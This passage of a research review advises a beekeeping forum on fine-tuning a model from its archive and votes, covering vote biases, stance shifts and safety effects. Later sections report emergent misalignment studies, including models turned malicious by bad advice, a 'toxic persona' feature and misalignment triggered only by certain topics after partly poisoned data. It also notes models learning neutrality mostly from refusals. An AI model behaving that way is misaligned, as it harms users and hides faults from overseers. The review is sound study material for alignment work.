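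VASTU also casts some doubt on the GPT-4 verdicts in the ComPO experiments. GPT-4o did only a little better than chance at recognising what communities approve, so GPT-4, an earlier model from the same family, is a questionable judge of that approval. GPT-4 matched the human majority in about 70 per cent of cases, but those people were also predicting what a community would like.

Recognising which comments a community values is also different from sharing its values. A magazine editor may know which letters will please readers who refuse all chemicals, and still use them on her own hives every August. Similarly, a classifier could learn which comments the beekeepers upvote without any change in what a chat model advises. The forum could use the classifier to rank several draft answers and show the newcomer the best one, or to label new pairs for DPO. Only training on the new pairs would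 change what the model tends to write, and the forum would still have to ask its fifty questions to find out whether the model's stance had changed.

### What else a vote measures

If votes partly reward something other than values, such as humour, a model trained on them will learn that too. A joke about wasps may get more votes than correct advice on wasp traps, and DPO would then treat the joke as the better answer. How much this matters depends on the forum. Goyal and colleagues note that inside jokes do well in gaming communities, while *Identifying the social signals that drive online discussions* (2017) suggests that recycled jokes may score badly in communities built around expertise.

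Style also affects votes. *The Language of Approval* (Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan, 2025) analysed 11 million Reddit posts, adjusting for each author's reputation and the time of posting. Making a post more readable by one standard deviation raised its odds of a high score by about 40 per cent, while toxic language lowered the odds by only about 5 per cent. These estimates assume that no unmeasured difference between posts explains the result. If they are roughly right, a clearly written case for a minority view could outscore a muddled statement of the majority view.

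Timing and visibility strongly affect how many votes a comment gets. *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* (Ye, Grogan and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to rate 3.2 million comments in mental-health communities for qualities such as relevance and empathy. Comments from the first half-hour were rated lower than those from the next, yet earlier comments got a larger share of the votes. Across all comments, the correlation between votes and rated quality was only about 0.08. This may be partly because GPT-4's ratings differ from members' preferences, since VASTU found that similar models misjudge what communities like. The advantage of early comments doesn't depend on those ratings, and it was larger than in a simulation where voters arrived evenly over time and chose at random. Ye and colleagues suggest that comments near the top get more votes because they attract more attention.

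Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, demonstrated such a snowball effect by experiment. Their program gave random votes to Reddit posts and comments and checked the scores four days later. Excluding the program's own vote, a single downvote lowered a comment's final score by 37.4 per cent on average. An upvote raised the average score of posts by 11 per cent but had no clear effect on the average for comments. The ComPO rule corrects for the advantage of being posted early but not for the effect of early downvotes. If a later comment deserved to lead by 1.3 to 1 and its rival received one stray downvote, an effect of average size would increase the lead to about 2.1 to 1 and create a training pair.

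Votes also depend on who is writing. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (2019) found that an author's reputation affects votes on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. On Reddit, where most people are anonymous, *Talking to the crowd* (2015) found that the top comment rarely came from the participant with the best record of past scores. The beekeepers know one another, so their forum is probably closer to Stack Exchange, and a model trained on its votes may learn to sound like its most respected members.

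The first reply may influence votes on later replies by setting the tone or attracting readers who agree with it. No study seems to have measured this directly. *Anyone Can Become a Troll* (2017) provides the nearest evidence, finding that discussions that began with posts flagged as abusive went on to contain more flagged posts. If the first reply to a question about mites happened to favour treatment, later replies that agreed might get votes they wouldn't have got in another thread.

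*Thoughts on voting as approve/disapprove and agree/disagree*, a post about the discussion site LessWrong, argues that many people upvote only what they agree with, which gives arguments for existing conclusions an advantage. This bias makes it harder to find the best argument, but it is useful for learning the members' stances. A single vote mixes agreement with approval, so some forums now have separate votes for whether a comment is worth reading and whether the reader agrees with it. With both, the beekeepers could use agreement to learn what members believe about mites and approval to learn how a good answer should read.

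DPO can allow for some bad labels. *Would I Lie To You?* (2024) describes a version that assumes a fraction ε of the pairs are the wrong way round:

loss = (1 − ε) × loss(preferred, rejected) + ε × loss(rejected, preferred)

With ε = 0.1, the loss for a pair is lowest when the model gives the preferred answer a 90 per cent chance of winning, so training stops pushing the two answers apart at that point. This limits the damage from random errors, but not from votes that consistently favour jokes or well-known authors.

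The beekeepers can avoid several of these problems by collecting new judgements. They could show members two answers to the same question, in random order and without names or scores, and ask which one the forum's model should give. If a hundred members judged twenty pairs each, the forum would have 2,000 labels uninfluenced by early votes or familiar names. That is too few to replace the archive's votes, but enough to check how often those votes match members' side-by-side choices.

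## Which opinions a model takes from its training text

Training on posts or votes can change how a model writes without changing what it recommends, so the beekeepers need evidence that a model also picks up the community's opinions. Most researchers who have looked for this evidence studied political groups, partly because national surveys record what those groups think. A beekeeping forum has no comparable record unless it polls its members.

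### Republican and Democratic tweets

In *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned two copies of GPT-2, a small base model from 2019, on 4.76 million tweets each. One copy was trained on tweets by people who followed at least two Republican politicians and no Democratic ones, and the other on tweets by people who followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones. All the tweets were posted before or just as a US election survey began in April 2020. In that survey, 3,080 adults rated 16 public figures and 14 social groups from 0 to 100.

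Each model completed phrases such as "Joe Biden is the" 1,000 times for each of the 30 names. A classifier scored the tone of every completion as −1, 0 or 1, and the average score represented the community's attitude toward that name. The task was to predict which party's supporters had rated each name more highly. The ranges in the table come from four versions of the phrase.

| Method | Names correct, % |
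|---|---:|
| Answering "Democrats" every time | 70.0 |
| GPT-2 without partisan training, with the party named in the prompt | 72.0–77.3 |
| GPT-3 Curie, with the party named in the prompt | 83.3–93.3 |
| Average tone of real tweets containing the surname or group name | 93.3 |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on each party's tweets | 84.7–97.3 |

Fine-tuning changed what the models wrote. After "Dr. Fauci is a", the Democratic model gave "hero" a probability of 10.4 per cent, while the Republican model gave it 2.1 per cent and ranked "liar" first. But the models got at most about 29 of 30 names right, and a simple search of the tweets got 28. Between 65 and 70 per cent of the tweets generated with the longest phrase also appeared in the training data. Much of the time, then, the models were repeating members' opinions about a name rather than inferring what members would think.

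The task also doesn't measure the size of a difference, so a model that exaggerated every disagreement between the parties would score as well as one that got the sizes right. If members have discussed a mite treatment by name, the beekeepers could learn nearly as much by searching their archive. They need a trained model mainly for questions that nobody has asked in quite the same form, and CommunityLM hardly tested those.

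### Forum text and news text

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) tested models with general statements instead of names. They further trained GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, on six collections of similar size, which were left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from Reddit and the same three kinds from news outlets. They then gave the models the political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that produces a social score and an economic score, each from −10 to 10. Negative scores mean liberal on the social scale and left-wing on the economic scale.

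RoBERTa filled the gap in "I ___ with this statement", and the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to words such as "agree" and "disagree". GPT-2 wrote a reply, which a second model classified. People checked 110 replies and agreed with the classifier on 97 per cent of those with a clear stance.

Models generally moved toward the political leaning of their training text, whether left or right. Most of the shifts were small, but RoBERTa's social score moved from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit text. Training RoBERTa for longer and on more text didn't push it to the ends of the scale. If that holds for other models, the beekeepers can't expect to strengthen a stance just by training on the archive more times.

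Forum text moved RoBERTa's social score by an average of 1.60 points, compared with 0.64 for news. The economic score moved more with news (0.90) than with forum text (0.61). Feng and colleagues suggest that news covers economics more, while people on forums argue about social issues. The averages are hard to interpret, though, because a shift of 6.00 in just one of three forum-trained models would bring their average to 2.00, unless moves in opposite directions cancelled out. The explanation is still plausible, and if it is right, the beekeepers' archive will mostly change a model's opinions on subjects that members discuss.

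### Emotion and moral language

A group's values also show in what makes its members angry and which principles they appeal to. He, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Inducing Political Bias Allows Language Models Anticipate Partisan Reactions to Controversies*, tested whether a model learns these from partisan training. They fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 7B on the CommunityLM tweets and put an instruction naming the political side before each tweet, so that one model could write for either side.

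The model wrote 1,000 responses on each of 16 topics. Classifiers labelled each response's stance, emotions, and appeals to moral concerns such as fairness, loyalty and purity. The researchers compared the mix of labels with the mix in real tweets about COVID-19, tweets about abortion, and tweets by members of Congress. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two mixes are identical and grows as they become more different.

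Fine-tuning brought the model's moral language closer to that of the real tweets in all 22 comparisons. Emotion also moved closer in 19 of 20 comparisons, excluding one topic whose figures duplicate a row in the stance results. Stance moved closer in only 15 of 32, with improvement in nine of ten comparisons on COVID-19 but only two of ten on abortion.

Part of the contrast arises because a chat model starts out calm and polite, very unlike a tweet, so its emotional tone had much more room to change. On fetal personhood, the emotional divergence for liberals fell from 2.33 to 0.27, while the stance divergence rose from 0.33 to 0.39. The abortion tweets also date from 2022, about two years after the training text ended, so people's arguments may have changed. Even so, the result fits next-token training, which mostly rewards matching the manner of the text. A beekeeping model could sound convincingly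 indignant about chemicals while recommending them more often than the members do.

### Communities that share members' attention

Most online groups are more mixed than Twitter users chosen for following only one party. *Reading Between the Tweets* (He, Rao and colleagues, 2024) sorted 135,000 Twitter users into communities by the news outlets they shared. In the 20 largest, the proportion of liberal tweets ranged from 5 to 96 per cent. The researchers then fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 for each one.

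They also tried message passing, which lets each model learn from neighbouring communities. At intervals during training, they replaced a community's text with the same amount of text drawn from all the communities it retweeted, including itself, in proportion to how often it retweeted each one. If half of the beekeepers' reposts came from their own forum, 40 per cent from a gardening forum and 10 per cent from an organic farming one, the new training text would have the same proportions. The method kept each community's original ratio of liberal to conservative tweets.

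The first test was to rank the communities by how warmly they felt about each of the 30 names from the CommunityLM survey. Ordinary fine-tuning reached an average rank correlation of 0.42 with the expected order, where 1 is a perfect match, and message passing raised it to 0.49. The second test was to rank the names within one community, and neither method did better than 0.16. The models could tell communities apart to some extent but were poor at describing any one community's preferences, which is the ability a forum wants.

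Most of the gain in the first test may have had little to do with real connections between communities. With randomly assigned connections, the correlation still rose to 0.47, about 70 per cent of the full improvement.

Nobody surveyed these communities, so the answer key's expected rating for each one was an average of the survey's liberal and conservative ratings, weighted by the community's share of each kind of tweet. For any name, this ranks the communities from most to least liberal, or the reverse, so a model that had correctly learned an unusual opinion in one community would score lower for it.

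### How early a stance changes in training

Bhatia and colleagues measured stances repeatedly during post-training, using their 550 value questions. They started from four base models: Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion. They recorded two quantities for each stance on each topic:

drift magnitude = probability of the stance after training − probability before

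drift time = share of training steps needed to come close to the stance's highest or lowest probability

"Close" means within the 95 per cent confidence interval around that extreme. If the probability of supporting mite treatment rose from 0.30 to 0.55, and had come close to 0.55 a fifth of the way through, the magnitude would be 0.25 and the time 0.20.

The first stage was supervised training on instructions and responses. One set of models trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, and another on Alpaca, in which an older OpenAI model wrote most of the instructions and all of the responses. On immigration, WildChat raised the probability that the 3-billion-parameter Llama would be neutral by 0.38, and the change was nearly complete after 9 per cent of training. Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01, but increased support for immigration by 0.15.

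The shift may have come even earlier, since the researchers saved the WildChat models only every 500 steps, or about 8 per cent of the run, and could hardly have detected it sooner. But 9 per cent of this run is about 69,000 examples, far more than a small forum could supply in questions and answers.

The stances in the datasets largely explain the difference. Bhatia and colleagues classified the relevant examples in each dataset by stance, and found that 72 per cent of those in WildChat were neutral and 67 per cent of those in Alpaca were supportive. Of 500 neutral WildChat examples they then examined, 62 per cent were refusals and 38 per cent were balanced discussions. Models trained on WildChat therefore learned their neutrality from examples that were mostly refusals, even though people use the dataset to teach models to follow instructions.

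These datasets contain an assistant's answers, not a community's writing. WildChat's users wrote their own questions, but training computed the error only on the responses. The experiment therefore doesn't show how far a forum's posts would shift a base model's opinions. It does suggest that the mix of stances in the beekeepers' question-and-answer set will matter a great deal, and that the beekeepers should count them before training. They should also check the stances in any general instruction examples they add to preserve the model's other abilities.

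### Preference pairs with similar or opposite values

In the second stage, Bhatia and colleagues trained the resulting models on two standard collections of preference pairs, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They compared DPO with PPO, a form of reinforcement learning that uses a separate reward model, and SimPO, which resembles DPO but has no frozen reference copy of the model. SimPO's training signal fades once the preferred answer leads by a set margin.

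They call the resulting changes in stance minimal. Many were around 0.1 or less, but SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27, which is hard to call minimal. They attribute the small changes to standard preference pairs, in which the two answers usually express similar values and differ in length, tone or style. If both answers recommend treating for mites and people prefer the shorter one, the pair teaches the model to be brief.

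To test this, they had another model answer 9,453 prompts twice, once in support of a value and once against it. In one version of the training, they marked the supportive answers as preferred, and in the other, the opposing ones. The table shows how much the probability of the preferred stance changed for the 3-billion-parameter Llama that had first been trained on WildChat.

| Topic | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
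|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Abortion | Support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Climate action | Support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| Climate action | Oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |
| Immigration | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |

Training with DPO on clearly opposed answers could turn a mostly neutral model into a strong supporter or opponent of abortion. Bhatia and colleagues argue that DPO strengthens stances a model already leans towards and only partly shifts the model towards others. The immigration results fit this claim, but on abortion and climate action, training for opposition produced the larger change. The results for Qwen3 4B fit the claim better. When they trained it to oppose climate action, its support fell by 0.37, but most of that shifted to neutral answers, and opposition rose by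 only 0.08.

The differences between the methods are less certain than they appear in the table. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, was 20 times higher for DPO than for PPO or SimPO. The researchers took these settings from recommended practice for each method, so the comparison reflects how people normally use them but doesn't show how much of DPO's larger effect comes from its formula.

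For the beekeepers, the total number of vote pairs matters less than the number in which the two replies take different stances. If voters prefer a reply that advises counting mites first to one that advises treating by the label, the model learns about method, since both replies accept treatment. The forum could classify the stance of both replies in every pair before training. If only 200 of 3,000 pairs contain one reply that accepts treatment and one that refuses it, those 200 will supply most of the direct evidence about that choice, and members should check them by hand.

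### Evidence from newer models

Researchers have since tested how training text affects the opinions of newer models, though with other kinds of text. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) pairs politically charged datasets with control datasets for four tasks, including summarising and question answering. It reports that fine-tuning can affect a model's score on the test even when done with adapters. Training on one group's text may therefore shift the score for reasons unrelated to the group's opinions, so a control matters.

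In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on text about the same 52,304 topics from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia. They then measured how often the models accepted the arguments of simulated users with different politics.

Before this training, models from the Qwen and Llama families accepted left-leaning users' arguments more often, even when left-leaning and right-leaning users defended the same position. For example, both might oppose a tax increase, the left-leaning user because it burdens workers and the right-leaning user because the state is overreaching. Fine-tuning on different political text could largely remove or reverse the difference. This is evidence that training text changes which reasons a model accepts, although it doesn't measure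 the model's own stance. A model fine-tuned on the beekeepers' writing might accept an objection to chemicals based on the bees' health but dispute one based on cost.

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the text used to train Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They compared the stances in it with the models' own stances on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. The average correlation was 0.88. For Olmo 3, it was already 0.91 or higher in the base model, so a base model already has opinions before fine-tuning, and the forum's text has to shift them.

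The correlation doesn't show that the text caused the stances, as Ceron and colleagues acknowledge. It also rests on only eight issues. The pre-training collections are so similar (average correlation 0.96) that one model's stances would probably match another model's training text almost as well as its own.

Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 post by Engels and colleagues, which reports that supervised training similarly accounts for most of the safety properties of Google's Gemini. Nobody seems to have trained a current base model on a forum's archive and compared its stances with a survey of the forum's members, so the beekeepers would have to do that themselves.

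### How wording changes the result

A model's questionnaire score depends partly on how the questions are asked. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. They varied the contested terms in a question, the assumptions built into it and what the user revealed about themselves. The models' stances moved towards the position the wording conveyed. The researchers used both multiple-choice and open answers, so letting a model write freely doesn't remove the problem.

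The question "Should keepers treat their hives with synthetic chemicals?" is loaded. A keeper who treats would probably say "mite medicine" instead of "synthetic chemicals", and a model might respond more favourably to that wording. Models may also tend to agree with whatever statement they receive. A model that agrees with both "keepers should treat" and "keepers should not treat" has no consistent stance, but a test that used only the first statement would record full support for treatment.

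The studies differ a great deal in how they allowed for this.

| Study | Form of answer | Allowance for wording and chance |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Completes a phrase | Four phrases, reported separately, with 1,000 completions each |
| Feng and colleagues | Fills a gap or writes a reply | Ten random seeds for written replies |
| He and colleagues, partisan emotion | Writes tweets | One form of instruction, with 1,000 responses per topic |
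| He and colleagues, 20 communities | Completes a phrase | The same four phrases, in five runs |
| Bhatia and colleagues | Writes a reply | 50 different questions per topic, with five replies each |
| Ceron and colleagues | Agrees or disagrees | 72 versions of each statement, with 30 answers each |

Repeating a question reduces random error but does not remove the effect of its wording. In CommunityLM, changing the phrase changed accuracy by almost 13 percentage points, or about four names, which is more than the fine-tuned model's lead over a simple search. The 97.3 per cent figure is the best of four results, so it probably overstates the accuracy a user would get from a phrase chosen in advance.

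Ceron and colleagues dealt with the problem most thoroughly. They put each of 239 statements in six forms, including a negation and a version with the opposite meaning, and combined every form with 12 sets of instructions. A stance near zero meant that a model kept changing its answer. Even this method worked poorly on base models, which often didn't follow the instructions, and Pythia gave so many invalid answers that its correlation of 0.66 could be due to chance. Bhatia and colleagues asked 50 questions on each topic, which averages out some effects of phrasing. They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify 25,000 replies, which tested the classifier but not the questions, and it agreed with GPT-4o on 93 per cent.

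The beekeepers can write each of their fifty questions in four ways, two favouring treatment and two opposing it, and ask each version five times, which gives 1,000 answers before training and 1,000 after. Members should answer the same versions, since wording affects people's answers too. To check whether the forum's opinions caused any change, the beekeepers could train a second copy of the model on the same amount of text from a gardening forum that never mentions mites. If support for treatment rises by 0.20 in the beekeepers' model and by 0.08 in the gardeners' model, about 0.12 of the 0.20 rise probably comes from what the beekeepers wrote.

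## Effects beyond stated opinions

Training on the archive might raise a model's support for mite treatment from 0.35 to 0.55 on the beekeepers' fifty questions, but that wouldn't show whether the model would put the treatment on a keeper's shopping list. Training could also make the model ruder or more willing to help someone poison a neighbour's hives, and the next update could undo the change in its answers.

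### From survey answers to decisions

Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, tested whether changing a model's stated values also changes its decisions. They wrote 594 statements expressing ten basic values listed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as security, achievement and conformity. Three open models rated how strongly each statement motivated their actions, from 1 to 6. The researchers then trained an adapter on a model's own ratings, but changed the rating to 1 for every statement about one value, such as security. They trained a control adapter on the same statements with the original ratings, so any difference between the two adapters should come from the changed ratings.

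On statements left out of training, ratings for the lowered value fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points on average, and ratings for other values moved by less than 0.6. The models then judged posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one example, the writer has only just got out of debt and refuses to lend a large sum to a struggling friend. Lowering the value of security should make a model more inclined to blame the writer. The score for each post was

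gain = change in p(expected verdict) − change in p(opposite verdict) + ½ × change in p(neutral)

so moving 10 percentage points directly from the opposite verdict to the expected one gives a gain of 20. GPT-4o decided which value was at stake in each post, and people who checked a tenth of its labels mostly found them reasonable.

| Value lowered | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
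| Self-direction | 12.5 | 25.6 | 8.7 |
| Achievement | 13.7 | 19.2 | 39.6 |
| Power | −0.9 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Security | 10.6 | 12.4 | 60.7 |
| Conformity | −3.6 | −2.4 | −3.0 |
| Benevolence | 3.5 | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| Universalism | 3.6 | 8.2 | 14.6 |
| Average, weighted by number of posts | 5.1 | 10.6 | 18.5 |

The same training had very different effects on different models and values. Security accounts for more than half of Qwen's average. Without it, Qwen's average would be 9.5 and Llama's 10.2, so the apparent ranking of the two models depends on that one value.

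Conformity didn't transfer to any of the three models, although its survey ratings had fallen. Nie and colleagues noticed that most conformity statements were about obeying rules or holding back. When GPT-4o rewrote them to describe actions, the gains became positive in all three models, though they stayed below 4. Rewriting statements about other values as restraint had the opposite effect, and Qwen's gain for universalism fell from 14.6 to −11.8. If forum text works the same way, "never put chemicals in a hive" would change a model's decisions less than "breed from the colonies that survive mites", even if the same members believe both.

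To test something closer to conduct than judging other people's quarrels, the researchers used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text games in which the player chooses actions, earns points for achievements and may harm other characters. Lowering achievement reduced the game score of all three models by 3 to 10 points and slightly reduced their harmful acts. Lowering power had no consistent effect, and Llama's score for seeking power rose by 5.5. The survey statements about power concern reputation and legitimate authority, which differ from what the games count as power.

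Training therefore changed decisions most clearly where the decision resembled the statements. A model trained on the beekeepers' arguments about mites may not order supplies that fit those arguments. The beekeepers can test this by having it fill in spring orders for fifty imaginary apiaries before and after training.

### Safety and reasoning after training on tweets

Earlier experiments showed that training on a community's writing easily changes a model's style but doesn't reliably teach it facts. Training text can also affect how a model works through problems. *Experiences Build Characters* (2026) reports that further training on text from different domains gave Llama 3 8B stable personality profiles, and that versions with weaker social traits did better at complex analysis. The study used only that model.

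Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, ran a broader test with ordinary social media posts. They continued next-token training of four chat models on about 1.2 million tokens of tweets, then trained each model on 5,000 general instruction examples. One set contained short, popular tweets, each with fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, replies and reposts. The control tweets each had more than 100 tokens and no likes, replies or reposts. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B, including a version trained on the instruction examples but no tweets.

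| Measure | No tweets | Long, ignored tweets | Short, popular tweets |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| School science, reasoning step by step, % correct | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 |
| Tasks on long texts, score | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 |
| Risk score on harmful requests | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 |
| Agreeableness | 75.6 | 75.3 | 64.3 |
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |

After training on short tweets, the model's most common reasoning failure was to answer without working through the problem first. The beekeepers' posts average 100 tokens, so the middle column is probably a better guide to how training would affect their model, and the reasoning losses in that column are small.

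The safety figures are more worrying. In a second comparison, GPT-4o-mini sorted the tweets by quality, and training only on the better ones raised the risk score to 83.8. Fine-tuning can evidently make a model less safe even when the training data contains nothing offensive. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews several similar results, including chat models that became less safe after training on general instructions or school mathematics. Even the score of 61.4 for the model trained without tweets may partly reflect this effect, because its instruction examples came from Alpaca, one of the datasets in that review.

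Xing and colleagues also separated the effects of length and popularity. Short tweets raised the risk score by 29 points compared with long ones, while popular tweets raised it by only 6 compared with ignored ones. Popularity harmed reasoning more, by 17 points compared with 10 for shortness. This is a warning for a forum that plans to train on its most upvoted posts, although beekeepers may value different things in a post than Twitter users do.

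The evidence on hostility is weaker. In Llama, agreeableness fell after training on short, popular tweets but rose from 71 to 82 after training on low-quality tweets. The psychopathy score comes from multiple-choice questions about concrete situations. As the share of low-quality tweets rose from none to all, it went from 26 to 27, 24, 9 and then 46, which is too erratic to support a strong claim about character. The beekeepers would learn more by reading a few hundred of their model's replies to rude and ignorant questions.

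### Emergent misalignment

A forum's archive also contains bad advice, and bad examples on one subject can change a model's behaviour on others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that neither secure code nor insecure code presented as educational caused this effect. The effect of training on faulty code can therefore depend on why somebody appears to be writing it.

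Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, extended the finding to advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and had GPT-4o write correct and incorrect answers. Training on any set of incorrect answers made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers didn't. After training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtle mistakes caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, so a plausible but wrong dose of mite treatment might be worse training material than a joke remedy.

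To find out why, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at once. They looked for features that had become more active after the bad training, then artificially strengthened or weakened each one. Strengthening one feature, which they named the "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. This fits the idea that a model learns many characters in pre-training. Harmful advice is more likely to come from a malicious character than from a helpful one, so training on it makes the malicious character more prominent everywhere.

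The effect has since appeared in many settings. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compiled 49 training datasets from this literature and found that 41 were reported to cause it. That proportion doesn't show how often ordinary text would cause the effect, because researchers usually built the datasets to produce misalignment. Six others come from related work, some of it on "weird generalisation", where a narrow habit in the training data spreads to unrelated behaviour.

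The beekeepers' archive differs from these datasets in ways that should weaken the effect. Bad advice is presumably a minority of the archive, and Wang and colleagues found that the degree of misalignment depends on the fraction of incorrect examples. Members often correct a dangerous suggestion in the next post, which may work somewhat like the educational framing. In a raw thread, the suggestion also comes from one member among many. If the forum converts its threads into questions and answers, it removes the last two protections, because each answer becomes the assistant's own and loses the correction that followed it.

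Diluting harmful training data with unrelated text doesn't always reduce misalignment much. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that adding unrelated conversations to bad financial, medical and sports advice left the misalignment largely in place. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned two smaller models on similar advice, also mixed with chat data, and found significant misalignment in only one of six combinations, at 18 per cent.

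*Conditional misalignment* (2026) suggests that a diluted effect can also be hidden. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were fine-tuned on recipes, of which 10 to 30 per cent were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe recipes for other food. The fine-tuned models gave no misaligned answers to general questions. They did give some to questions related to fish or the sea, and did so more often when a larger share of the recipes was poisonous. If the archive's ugliest threads are all about neighbours who spray their gardens, the beekeepers' model could pass every general test and still give vicious answers when a newcomer mentions a neighbour. The beekeepers should write test questions about the subjects of their worst threads.

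A few researchers have used real human writing. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained chat models on chemistry questions from Stack Exchange, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each. Both sets caused broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more. It is surprising that good answers from an expert community caused any. Part of the explanation may be that any further training can make a model lose safety habits, since a falling score from an automatic judge doesn't show whether the model has become malicious or only careless. Wang and colleagues' results were more reassuring, because human-written data caused broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned.

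These experiments all started with post-trained models. Nobody seems to have trained a base model on a forum's raw threads and then looked for emergent misalignment, so the beekeepers would probably be the first to try it.

### Reversing a value in the weights

Fine-tuning changes a model's values and its other habits through the same weight adjustments. Agarwal and Choudhury (2026), in *Geometry of Values*, tried to separate them in Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. They generated 12,000 two-option dilemmas, each setting two of three values (honesty, justice and autonomy) against each other. In one, a teenager must decide whether to tell their parents that a younger sibling is lying about homework. They trained each model to always choose the option favouring one value, and it then did so on more than 98 per cent of new generated dilemmas and over 90 per cent of a small set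 written by people.

Subtracting the original weights from the trained ones gives the total change, Δ. If Δ contained only a preference for honesty over justice, then subtracting it from the original model should produce a preference for justice over honesty. Instead, this produced garbage, because Δ also contained what the model had learned about answering in the required form. To isolate that part, Agarwal and Choudhury took two models trained on another pair of values, with opposite preferences, and averaged their changes so that the preferences would largely cancel:

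instruction part = ½ × (Δ justice over autonomy + Δ autonomy over justice)

value part = Δ honesty over justice − its component along the instruction part

reversed model = original + γ₁ × instruction part − γ₂ × value part

The multipliers γ₁ and γ₂ were chosen by trying many combinations. For the larger model, the reversed version was usually at least 97 per cent as accurate as a model trained directly on the opposite preference. The main exception was honesty against justice in Hindi, at about 85 per cent.

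It should be possible to combine a preference for honesty over justice with one for justice over autonomy to get a model that favors honesty over autonomy, but the models built this way answered almost at random. The directions for different pairs of values were more than 80 degrees apart, which means they had almost nothing in common. Each direction seems to encode a preference between two particular values rather than a position on a general scale.

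If the beekeepers reversed the adapter that favours treatment to make a version for members who refuse chemicals, that would at best change which option the model picks. The reversed adapter could not supply the reasons those members give, such as breeding resistant bees, because those reasons are in the members' own posts.

### Later training

The forum may want to finish training with general conversation examples, so that its model can talk to newcomers, and it may update the model every year. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, studied how such later training affects a value learned earlier. They trained a copy of the chat model Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,700 generated documents, such as institutional reports, that linked being a helpful AI assistant with concern for animals. The documents presented animal welfare as something that competent institutions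 take into account, without ever telling the reader to care about animals. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of the model on questions about animals with compassionate answers.

Their test has 26 questions about situations such as farming and wildlife management. It scores answers on criteria such as whether they consider the animals' interests and offer less harmful alternatives.

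| Later instruction examples | Trained on documents, % | Trained on questions and answers, % |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 76.8 | 40.4 |
| 2,500 | 47.9 | 41.7 |
| 5,000 | 52.2 | 51.7 |

The model trained on the documents had a large lead, which shrank after 2,500 unrelated examples and was gone after 5,000, with both models ending at about 52 per cent. General instruction training also raises scores on this test, probably by making a model better at answering questions of any kind, so the loss of the lead doesn't prove that the compassion had gone.

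The initial lead doesn't isolate the effect of format either, because the document model trained on 27 times as many relevant tokens as the other model (5.12 million versus 0.19 million). Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also both wrote the documents and graded the answers. Scores were 8 to 9 points lower when models from two other companies wrote the documents, and some of that gap may reflect the judge's bias toward its own style.

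One effect did last through later instruction training. The documents never mentioned humans, yet models trained on them showed more compassion towards humans than models trained on similar documents about urban density. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also found that documents attributing compassion to AI assistants worked better than documents about animal welfare alone. A forum's archive contains nothing about how an AI assistant should treat bees, so the beekeepers might add a short description of their model and the views it is meant to express.

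*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found more lasting effects in 6.9-billion-parameter models trained from scratch. Adding text about well-behaved AI systems to the pre-training data made the models better behaved, and the improvement persisted through post-training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh started from a model that had already been through post-training, and they suggest that this difference in order matters.

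However, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) is evidence against order as the full explanation. OpenAI started with a model about the size of its o4-mini that had only been pre-trained, and trained two copies on 230,000 of the documents released with *Alignment Pretraining*. One copy trained on stories in which an AI behaves well, and the other on stories in which it behaves badly. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then had the same reasoning training.

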